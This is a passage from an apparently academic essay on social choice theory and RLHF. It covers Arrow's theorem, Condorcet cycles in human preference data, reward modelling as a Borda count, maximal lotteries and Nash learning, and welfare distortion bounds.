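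Mishra correctly states Sen's result that a rule satisfying unanimity for every profile of preferences can guarantee the rights of at most one person. But in his discussion of policy, he says that any AI built with RLHF will be "misaligned with every user in some dimension", which doesn't follow. Sen proved only that unanimity and individual rights conflict for some profiles. The conflict need not arise for the preferences people actually have, and where it does arise, it need not affect every user.

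A simpler argument supports a weaker conclusion. A model that gives everyone the same answer can't satisfy two people who want opposite answers. This is important, but we don't need a theorem to see it, and Mishra grants that his own conclusion might seem obvious.

Building models for specific groups would reduce this kind of disagreement. It wouldn't formally escape either theorem, since both apply to groups as small as two people, but it would help to the extent that members' preferences are similar enough to avoid the troublesome profiles. Some questions are also unsuitable for group-specific models. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) distinguishes preferences that a developer can personalize from judgments that must affect all users. How to explain a mathematics problem looks like the first kind, and how to discuss a conspiracy theory looks more like the second.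 How to describe party X is probably also the second kind.

### Do the theorems fit real annotation?

Arrow's theorem concerns rules that receive a complete ranking from every person. Real annotators each compare only a few of the practically endless possible answers, and different annotators see different ones. The annotators may not represent the users, and their choices are noisy. The developer also wants a reward model that can score answers nobody has compared, rather than a winner. Because of these differences, Dai and Fleisig think the classic results need adjustment before anyone applies them to RLHF. They warn against reading Arrow's theorem as proof that direct public input is untenable.

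*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* reaches a similar conclusion in 2026, calling Arrow-style results "suggestive but not directly dispositive" because a model's possible outputs form a vast, structured space and the model changes while the data come in. The size of the space seems to me a weak reason, because three answers to one prompt are enough for Arrow's theorem. Even if every annotator ranked every answer, the developer would face exactly Arrow's problem. A reward model would still return a consistent ranking, because its scores are numbers. If no annotator were a dictator, either unanimity or IIA would therefore have to fail for some profile. The better reason for caution in applying the theorem is that a developer may be quite willing to give up IIA.

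Adapting the conditions to RLHF can also change what they mean. Dai and Fleisig's version of the Condorcet condition uses the average difference in people's utility, which they say captures the idea of majority preference. But if nine people gain 1 unit from answer A over answer B and a tenth person loses 10, most people prefer A even though B has the higher average utility.

Tianyi Qiu takes up the missing data directly. Qiu (2024), in *Representative Social Choice*, models a mechanism that sees only a random sample of people's opinions on a random sample of issues, and must choose a policy for the whole population. For yes-or-no issues there is good news. With enough samples, choosing the policy that agrees most often with the sampled opinions comes close to the best available policy for the population. The number of samples needed is

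$$|S| \ge \frac{c}{\epsilon^2}\,\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{C})\left(\log \mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{C}) + \log\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \log\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

where $\epsilon$ is the tolerated gap between the sample and the population, $\delta$ is the tolerated chance of exceeding it, and $c$ is a constant. $\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{C})$ measures how flexible the available policies are. A more flexible model needs more opinions, because it can more easily fit the quirks of a sample, and halving the tolerated gap takes a little over four times as many.

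A similar result holds for issues with three or more outcomes, as long as the number of issues is finite. The mechanism scores each policy against every sampled opinion, and with enough samples, the policy with the highest average score comes close to the best average score any policy could get across the whole population. But sampling does not avoid Arrow's problem for issues of this kind. Qiu proves that if the mechanism may return any combination of rankings, it cannot satisfy probabilistic versions of unanimity and IIA together with a condition on how its results converge. In a stronger theorem, Qiu lets the issues depend on one another and traces the impossibility to a cyclic structure in the outcomes the mechanism can choose from.

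Qiu treats the annotation of language models as a yes-or-no case because annotators compare two answers at a time. This is right for each comparison alone, but the comparisons are connected, and no ranking can agree with every majority in a Condorcet cycle.

### What a cycle does to a reward model

In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) say that a reward model captures majority preferences if it gives the higher score to whichever of two responses the majority prefers. Assuming no ties, they prove that such a reward model exists exactly when the majority preferences contain no Condorcet cycle. Their definition is weak, because the scores only have to be in the right order and need not reflect the size of each majority.

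*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives an example of what goes wrong in training. Suppose that two thirds of choices favour A over B, two thirds favour B over C, and two thirds favour C over A. Under the usual formula, a two-thirds preference requires a score gap of $\log 2$, about 0.69. The three gaps would have to add up to about 2.08, but the gaps between A and B, B and C, and C and A always add up to zero. The reward model's best fit gives all three answers the same score, which predicts an even split on every pair.

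Dong and colleagues add that a cycle affects a reward model only if the model's internal representation distinguishes between the answers in it. If the representation treats two of them as identical, the cycle disappears, but so does real information about what people prefer. In their experiments with synthetic data and with ratings of jokes and sushi, total error was often lowest when the representation had an intermediate level of detail.

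How likely are cycles? Liu and colleagues use the Luce model, in which every response has a weight and each annotator builds a ranking by drawing responses one at a time, with chances proportional to the weights. With at least three annotators, $n$ responses, and weights that all lie between two fixed positive numbers, they prove that

$$P(\text{cycle}) \ge 1 - c_1 e^{-c_2 n}$$

The constants depend on the number of annotators and the limits on the weights. As the number of *responses* grows, a cycle among them becomes almost certain. Dong and colleagues misreport this as a result about a growing number of annotators. In the Luce model, adding annotators generally makes cycles rarer, because the majority in each pairwise comparison becomes more likely to favor the response with the larger weight. For three responses with weights 4, 2 and 1, the probability of a cycle is about 2.5% with three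 annotators and less than 0.1% with 101.

This result assumes that all annotators draw their rankings from the same distribution, so their disagreement is chance variation rather than a clash of values. It also limits how far the weights can differ, so even the worst response can be ranked above the best. If the largest weight is ten times the smallest, each annotator has a one-in-eleven chance of ranking them that way, even if the worst response is gibberish. With thousands of such responses and a handful of annotators, it isn't surprising that some majorities form a cycle. Liu and colleagues found by simulation that with only three responses, about 6% of the possible mixes of rankings produce a cycle.

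### How often do people's preferences form cycles?

Some of the best direct evidence comes from pictures. Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *TASTE*, had two panels of five professional designers compare AI-made posters, logos and similar work. For each of nine criteria, a panel ranked four images for each of 80 prompts. The researchers also drew groups of five people and four options from older datasets, which makes the rates comparable:

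| Rankings | Share with a Condorcet cycle |
|---|---|
| Random rankings | 21% |
| Designers, depending on the criterion | 6–15% |
| Film ratings | 15% |
| Sushi preferences | 11% |
| Photo-style AI images (HPSv2 test data) | 6% |

Cycles are thus a minority of cases, but not a negligible one. The designers' rankings produced the fewest cycles on whether an image contained the right text, and the most on overall preference and spatial accuracy. For five of the nine criteria, 80 prompts were too few to distinguish the rate of cycles statistically from the rate under random ranking. If much of the disagreement is noise, cycles are also more common in panels of five than they would be in a large population. Taste in posters may be a poor guide to disagreement about abortion or free speech.

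Large electorates do seem to have fewer cycles. *BallotRank* (2026) reports that 536 of 538 US ranked-choice elections and 1,056 of 1,070 Scottish council elections had a Condorcet winner, a candidate who beats every other one head to head. Only 74% of 22,309 online polls had one, though some of the rest may have had ties rather than cycles. Elections also offer a short list of candidates, whom voters may place on a familiar political spectrum, whereas a model can give any number of answers.

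*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes how data was prepared for a set of text reward models, lists near ties, subjective tasks and conflicting groups of annotators as the usual sources of inconsistency. Its pipeline corrects or gives less weight to comparisons that create cycles if they contradict a trusted reward model. This is sensible when the cause is a careless click, but when groups conflict, it settles the conflict in favour of whoever shaped the trusted model.

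Often the data contain no majority to examine. The training part of HPSv2 has only one annotator per comparison. According to Dong and colleagues' summary, *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) shows that RLHF respects majority preferences under this condition. But one person's choice is weak evidence of what most people want.

People can also disagree persistently even when cycles are rare. Zhu and colleagues conclude from their low cycle rates that the designers shared a weak common taste and did not split into factions, but factions can produce low rates too. If three designers always rank one way and two always rank the opposite way, the majority's preferences never form a cycle, and the same two people lose every time. A reward model could capture those majority preferences perfectly. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* finds that RLHF can produce a model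 nearly as useful on average as the best possible one, provided the training data match the outputs of the starting model. But a model that is useful on average could still suit the two outvoted designers badly.

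## Which voting rule is already inside AI training, and can a better one be chosen?

Reward modelling assumes that a single true reward function lies behind all the annotators' choices, and treats disagreement as noise. When annotators want different things, fitting the reward model combines their preferences by a rule that nobody chose. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argue in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that developers should choose this rule openly. They conclude from Arrow's theorem that a rule for combining rankings must weaken the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) condition to avoid dictators, oligarchs and vetoes.

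### Before anyone counts

Developers have mostly recruited annotators through services such as Mechanical Turk and Upwork. Conitzer and colleagues suggest selecting people the way organisers select representative citizens' assemblies, or letting people elect representatives or delegate to them. Small children and animals would need others to represent them.

The feedback format should also be natural to give, informative about what people value, and usable in training. Free-text comments are natural and informative, but developers in 2024 could not easily train on them. Sorting answers alphabetically would be easy for anyone, but the developer would learn nothing about what people value.

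The options people choose between can be defined in more than one way. Nobody could compare all the possible settings of a neural network, so annotators usually compare a few sample answers. The options could also be probability distributions over answers, since a model can answer a contested question differently on different occasions.

Conitzer and colleagues propose two places in RLHF for an explicit aggregation rule. One is right after the annotators' judgments. Several jurors rank the same answers, the rule combines their rankings, and the developer trains the reward model on the result. The other comes later. The developer trains a model $\psi$ to predict how a person with features $f_i$ would rate answer $y$ to prompt $x$, simulates a representative sample of $N$ people, and combines their predicted ratings with a rule $W$, such as the mean or the median:

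$$r(x,y) = W\big(\psi(x,f_1,y),\ldots,\psi(x,f_N,y)\big)$$

Juries are expensive, because several people must judge every prompt. Simulation can correct for an unrepresentative pool of annotators, but if its predictions stereotype some group, the developer will count opinions that the group's members don't hold.

Annotators may also exaggerate. Suppose three people honestly rate an answer 3, 6 and 6, so the mean is 5. If the first reports 0 instead, the mean falls to 4, closer to the rating she wants, while the median stays at 6. Under the median rule, nobody can bring the result closer to their own rating by lying, though the rule ignores how far below the median an honest rating is.

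Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, look for similar protection for a whole model. Assuming that each person's utility is a weighted sum of fixed features, they show that nobody gains by lying if people vote separately on each choice the model will face. The same is true of a random dictatorship, which picks one person by lottery and follows that person's preferences. Everyone can have an equal chance of being picked, and a single model can reproduce the lottery's average effects, so the developer doesn't have to base the whole system on one person's preferences.

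### Reward training as a Borda count

Under ideal conditions, standard reward training ranks answers by their Borda count. Ernst Zermelo published the core of this result in a 1929 paper on tournaments, and *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof for RLHF.

Suppose the developer knows what share of people prefer each answer to each other answer, and the reward model can give every answer any score. Let $P(y \succ z)$ be the share who prefer $y$ to $z$. The Borda score of $y$ is its average share against an answer $z$ picked at random from those in the comparisons:

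$$\mathrm{Borda}(y) = \mathbb{E}_z\big[P(y \succ z)\big]$$

If every answer is equally likely to be picked, this gives the same order as the Borda count. Training looks for the scores that make people's choices most likely. At the best scores, a small change in $r(y)$ no longer improves the fit, and setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\mathrm{Borda}(y) = \mathbb{E}_z\left[\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y)-r(z))}}\right]$$

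The right-hand side is the average share that the reward model predicts for $y$. It rises with $r(y)$ and depends on nothing else about $y$, so an answer with a higher Borda score must have a higher reward.

Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, illustrate the consequences with five people's favourite colours:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 2 | red, green, blue |
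| 3 | blue, red, green |

Red gets 7 points, blue 6 and green 2, so red wins although three of the five people put blue first. The best-fitting reward for red is about 0.3 higher than for blue, which implies that 58% of people prefer red to blue, but only 40% do. The error arises because each colour has a single reward for all its comparisons. Everyone prefers red to green, which raises red's reward, while only three in five prefer blue to green.

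Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, on 2,048 simulated comparisons from this group. After standard RLHF it answered "red" almost every time. When they left green out of the data, it answered "blue" almost every time.

Reward training also violates Arrow's version of IIA, which keeps the options fixed and changes the preferences. If the two voters in the first row moved green to last place, blue would lead red by 8 to 7, even though nobody had changed their order of red and blue. In the ideal case, reward training handles every profile, returns a consistent ranking and respects unanimity, so by Arrow's theorem it can avoid a dictator only by violating IIA.

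That trade-off may be reasonable. Red is nobody's last choice, whereas two people like blue least. Borda tends to favour answers that no group strongly objects to, though critics complain that it favours bland ones. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* suggests that when a model feels like "the safe average", the training formula may be part of the cause, alongside deliberate safety training. Developers may well want this from a chatbot, but it would be better if they chose it deliberately.

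The next stage of training can magnify a narrow Borda lead. In the ideal case, it multiplies the starting model's probability of each answer by a factor proportional to $e^{\beta r}$, where $r$ is the answer's reward and $\beta$ sets how strongly the developer pushes towards high rewards. With $\beta = 10$, red's lead of 0.3 multiplies the odds of red over blue by about 21.

Developers can change the rule by how they prepare the data. Halpern and colleagues point out that many keep only the majority's choice on each pair of answers. Reward training then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many others they beat by majority. Blue wins under this rule because it beats both other colours.

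Xiao and colleagues try to explain why RLHF works well in practice despite violating so many of social choice theory's conditions. But their result for comparisons that each have a single annotator guarantees little about the wider population. For example, if a different randomly chosen voter judged each pair of colours, red would beat both others 40% of the time and blue would do so 36% of the time. In the remaining 24% of cases, the judgments would form a cycle.

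### Near-duplicate answers

Conitzer and colleagues worry about clones, which are options that everyone ranks the same way relative to everything else. In their example, 52% of a group prefer a Chinese restaurant to an Indian one. Then somebody argues that the Chinese restaurant's two floors should count as separate options. Its supporters split evenly between the floors, and the Indian restaurant wins under plurality voting with 48% to 26% for each floor.

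Plurality voting splits support between duplicate options, but a Borda count can favour them. In the colour example, green comes directly after red in every ranking, so it is formally a clone of red. Red beat blue only because it earned extra points for ranking above green.

Language models constantly produce near-duplicates because they can word the same answer in many ways. The number of versions that annotators see depends on how the developer sampled them, and each version counts as another opponent in the Borda average. An answer's Borda score therefore rises if the sample contains many versions of an answer it beats.

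Halpern and colleagues describe a fix by Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang. It weights each answer by the share of the space of possible answers that lies closest to it, so answers in a crowded region count for less. Adding a near-copy then barely changes the rewards. The guarantee assumes that preferences change gradually between similar answers, so it would not help with red and green, which everyone tells apart. Somebody also has to decide how to measure similarity, and a computer may rate two answers as very similar when they differ only by the word "not".

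### When the reward model overrules everybody

Reward training respects unanimity in the ideal case because each answer's score can be set independently. Real reward models calculate scores from features that answers share, so changing one score changes others. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) proved in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that a reward model using a weighted sum of fixed features can score one answer above another that everyone prefers, even when it is fitted perfectly.

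Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain the geometry of the counterexample. For example, suppose answers differ only in detail and friendliness. Two thirds of annotators value both equally, while the rest want only less detail. They compare three answers that score (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0) on detail and friendliness, along with a near-copy of each. The two groups rank the three answers in opposite orders, and the best-fitting reward rises with detail but barely depends on friendliness.

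Now suppose the near-copy of the last answer is slightly less detailed than the original and friendlier by twice that amount. Both groups prefer the copy, but the reward model gives the original a higher score. Since the two answers are nearly identical, correcting this mistake would hardly improve the fit, but would worsen it on comparisons between answers that differ more.

More flexible reward models don't necessarily solve the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that, even with only three voters, unanimity can still fail when the reward model is a polynomial of any fixed degree or a neural network with one hidden layer of fixed width and bounded parameters. These cases are specially constructed, so they don't show how often such failures happen. Developers also often train the features along with the final score, and large groups of annotators rarely agree completely.

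Hollender and Kraiczy think the result matters more if the "voters" are a few principles in a constitution. One answer could easily be both more helpful and less toxic than another, and it would be strange to give the better answer a lower reward.

Ge and colleagues avoid the failure by adapting a voting rule to linear rewards instead of minimizing the usual loss. Hollender and Kraiczy keep the usual training but change the data. They prove that a linear reward model respects unanimity if the comparisons cover every direction in the feature space evenly and the distance between the two answers is the same in every pair. Without equal distances, even coverage doesn't guarantee this result.

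Majority preferences can still lose under these conditions, but Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that this is always a fault. If two groups want different things, a rule that follows every majority must switch entirely from the first group's wishes to the second's when the second group's share passes 50%, and a compromise may be better.

### Answering a cycle with a lottery

Maura-Rivero and colleagues propose a rule that returns probabilities instead of a ranking. Let $M(y,z) = P(y \succ z) - P(z \succ y)$ be the majority's margin for $y$ over $z$. A distribution $p$ over answers is a maximal lottery if, for every other distribution $q$,

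$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p,\; z \sim q}\big[M(y,z)\big] \ge 0$$

No other way of choosing answers has a positive average margin against this lottery, and such a lottery always exists. If one answer beats all the others, the lottery gives it probability 1, so our five voters get blue. For the 23 voters in the earlier Condorcet cycle, the lottery gives A a probability of 3/11, B 7/11 and C 1/11, so C, which won the Borda count, is the least likely choice.

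Nash learning from human feedback trains a model towards such a lottery by treating training as a game between two versions of the model. Both answer the same prompt, and each version's score is the probability that people prefer its answer. At equilibrium, no rival version can beat the model more than half the time. Developers approximate this by having a model play against its own outputs. When Maura-Rivero and colleagues tried such a method on a three-way cycle of colours, the model chose each colour about a third of the time. With standard RLHF, it settled on green, although the preferences did not favour green.

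Maura-Rivero and colleagues cite a 2020 proof by Brandl and Brandt that maximal lotteries are the only probabilistic rule that satisfies suitably adapted versions of Arrow's conditions. However, the rule gives the group no ranking, and two users may get different answers to the same question. Different answers seem fine for favourite colours and perhaps for contested political questions, but not for drug doses. Exact copies of an answer cause no problems, but Halpern and colleagues note that near-copies can change the lottery however similar they are.

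The lottery also doesn't share power between a majority and a minority. Liu and colleagues prove that if there is no cycle, one answer beats every other. The lottery then gives that answer all the probability, so a group of 49% could get nothing. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes a method that aims to represent groups in proportion to their size, but it cannot always follow the majority's ranking.

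### How much welfare can a rule lose?

In *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025), Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang compare the methods by average utility. They assume that each person assigns every answer a utility $u$ between 0 and 1, and picks A over B with probability $1/(1+e^{-\eta(u_A-u_B)})$. The higher $\eta$ is, the more reliably people pick the answer they value more. With $\eta = 5$, someone who values A at 1 and B at 0 picks A 99% of the time. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best possible average utility to the average utility the method achieves.

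Some loss is unavoidable. Suppose a fifth of people value one answer at 1 and all others at 0, while everybody else values that answer at 0 and all others at 0.1. With $\eta = 5$, people split almost exactly evenly on every pair. Yet the special answer has an average utility of 0.2 and the others only 0.08. If each person gives one comparison, no rule can tell which answer is special. Gölz and colleagues prove that with many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

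$$\frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}}$$

Nash learning achieves this bound. With $\eta = 5$ the bound is about 2.5, so Nash learning always reaches at least 39% of the best possible average. For RLHF with no limit on how far the model may move from its starting point, the proven guarantee is the square of this bound, about 6.4, or 16% of the best average. When $\eta$ is large, RLHF's worst case is at least about twice as bad as Nash learning's.

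The gap widens when the trained model has to stay close to the starting model, as it usually does. Nash learning keeps its guarantee, but RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with $\eta$, or without limit if the developer selects the two answers in a pair together instead of independently. The cause is a mismatch between the answers annotators compare and the answers the starting model gives. If annotators mostly compare A and B with a third answer that the starting model rarely gives, the rewards can be a poor guide to the choice between A and B. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* reaches its more favourable result by assuming no such mismatch. These distortion results also describe worst cases, and the favourable experiments of Maura-Rivero and colleagues used one prompt and at most three colours. It is therefore too early to conclude that Nash learning would make a typical chatbot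 better for its users.

Average utility is only one sensible goal. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to everyone with an answer worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. Both average 2, but someone who cares about equality would prefer the first. One comparison per annotator can't show which answer spreads utility more equally, but two can under fairly mild conditions. This fits Sen's view that more information is often the remedy for impossibility.

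### What remains a moral choice

The mathematics doesn't settle whose feedback should count, or how much. Standard voting rules treat everyone equally, but Conitzer and colleagues ask whether AI training should, since some annotators have more experience and some merely follow others. It seems reasonable to give doctors more weight on a drug's side effects, but doing the same on assisted dying would give one profession extra power over a moral question.

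Developers also have to decide which conditions matter. In the colour example, they can follow the majority and choose blue, or choose red because nobody ranks it last. Dai and Fleisig doubt that the requirement to elect a majority's first choice has a clear meaning for a reward model, which doesn't pick a winner.

Conitzer and colleagues, like Mishra, consider building several models instead of one, either by country or by grouping people after they give feedback. Halpern and colleagues warn that adapting a model to each user may reinforce what users already believe. Separate systems could also conflict with one another, and may not be feasible when a government needs one system for all its citizens.
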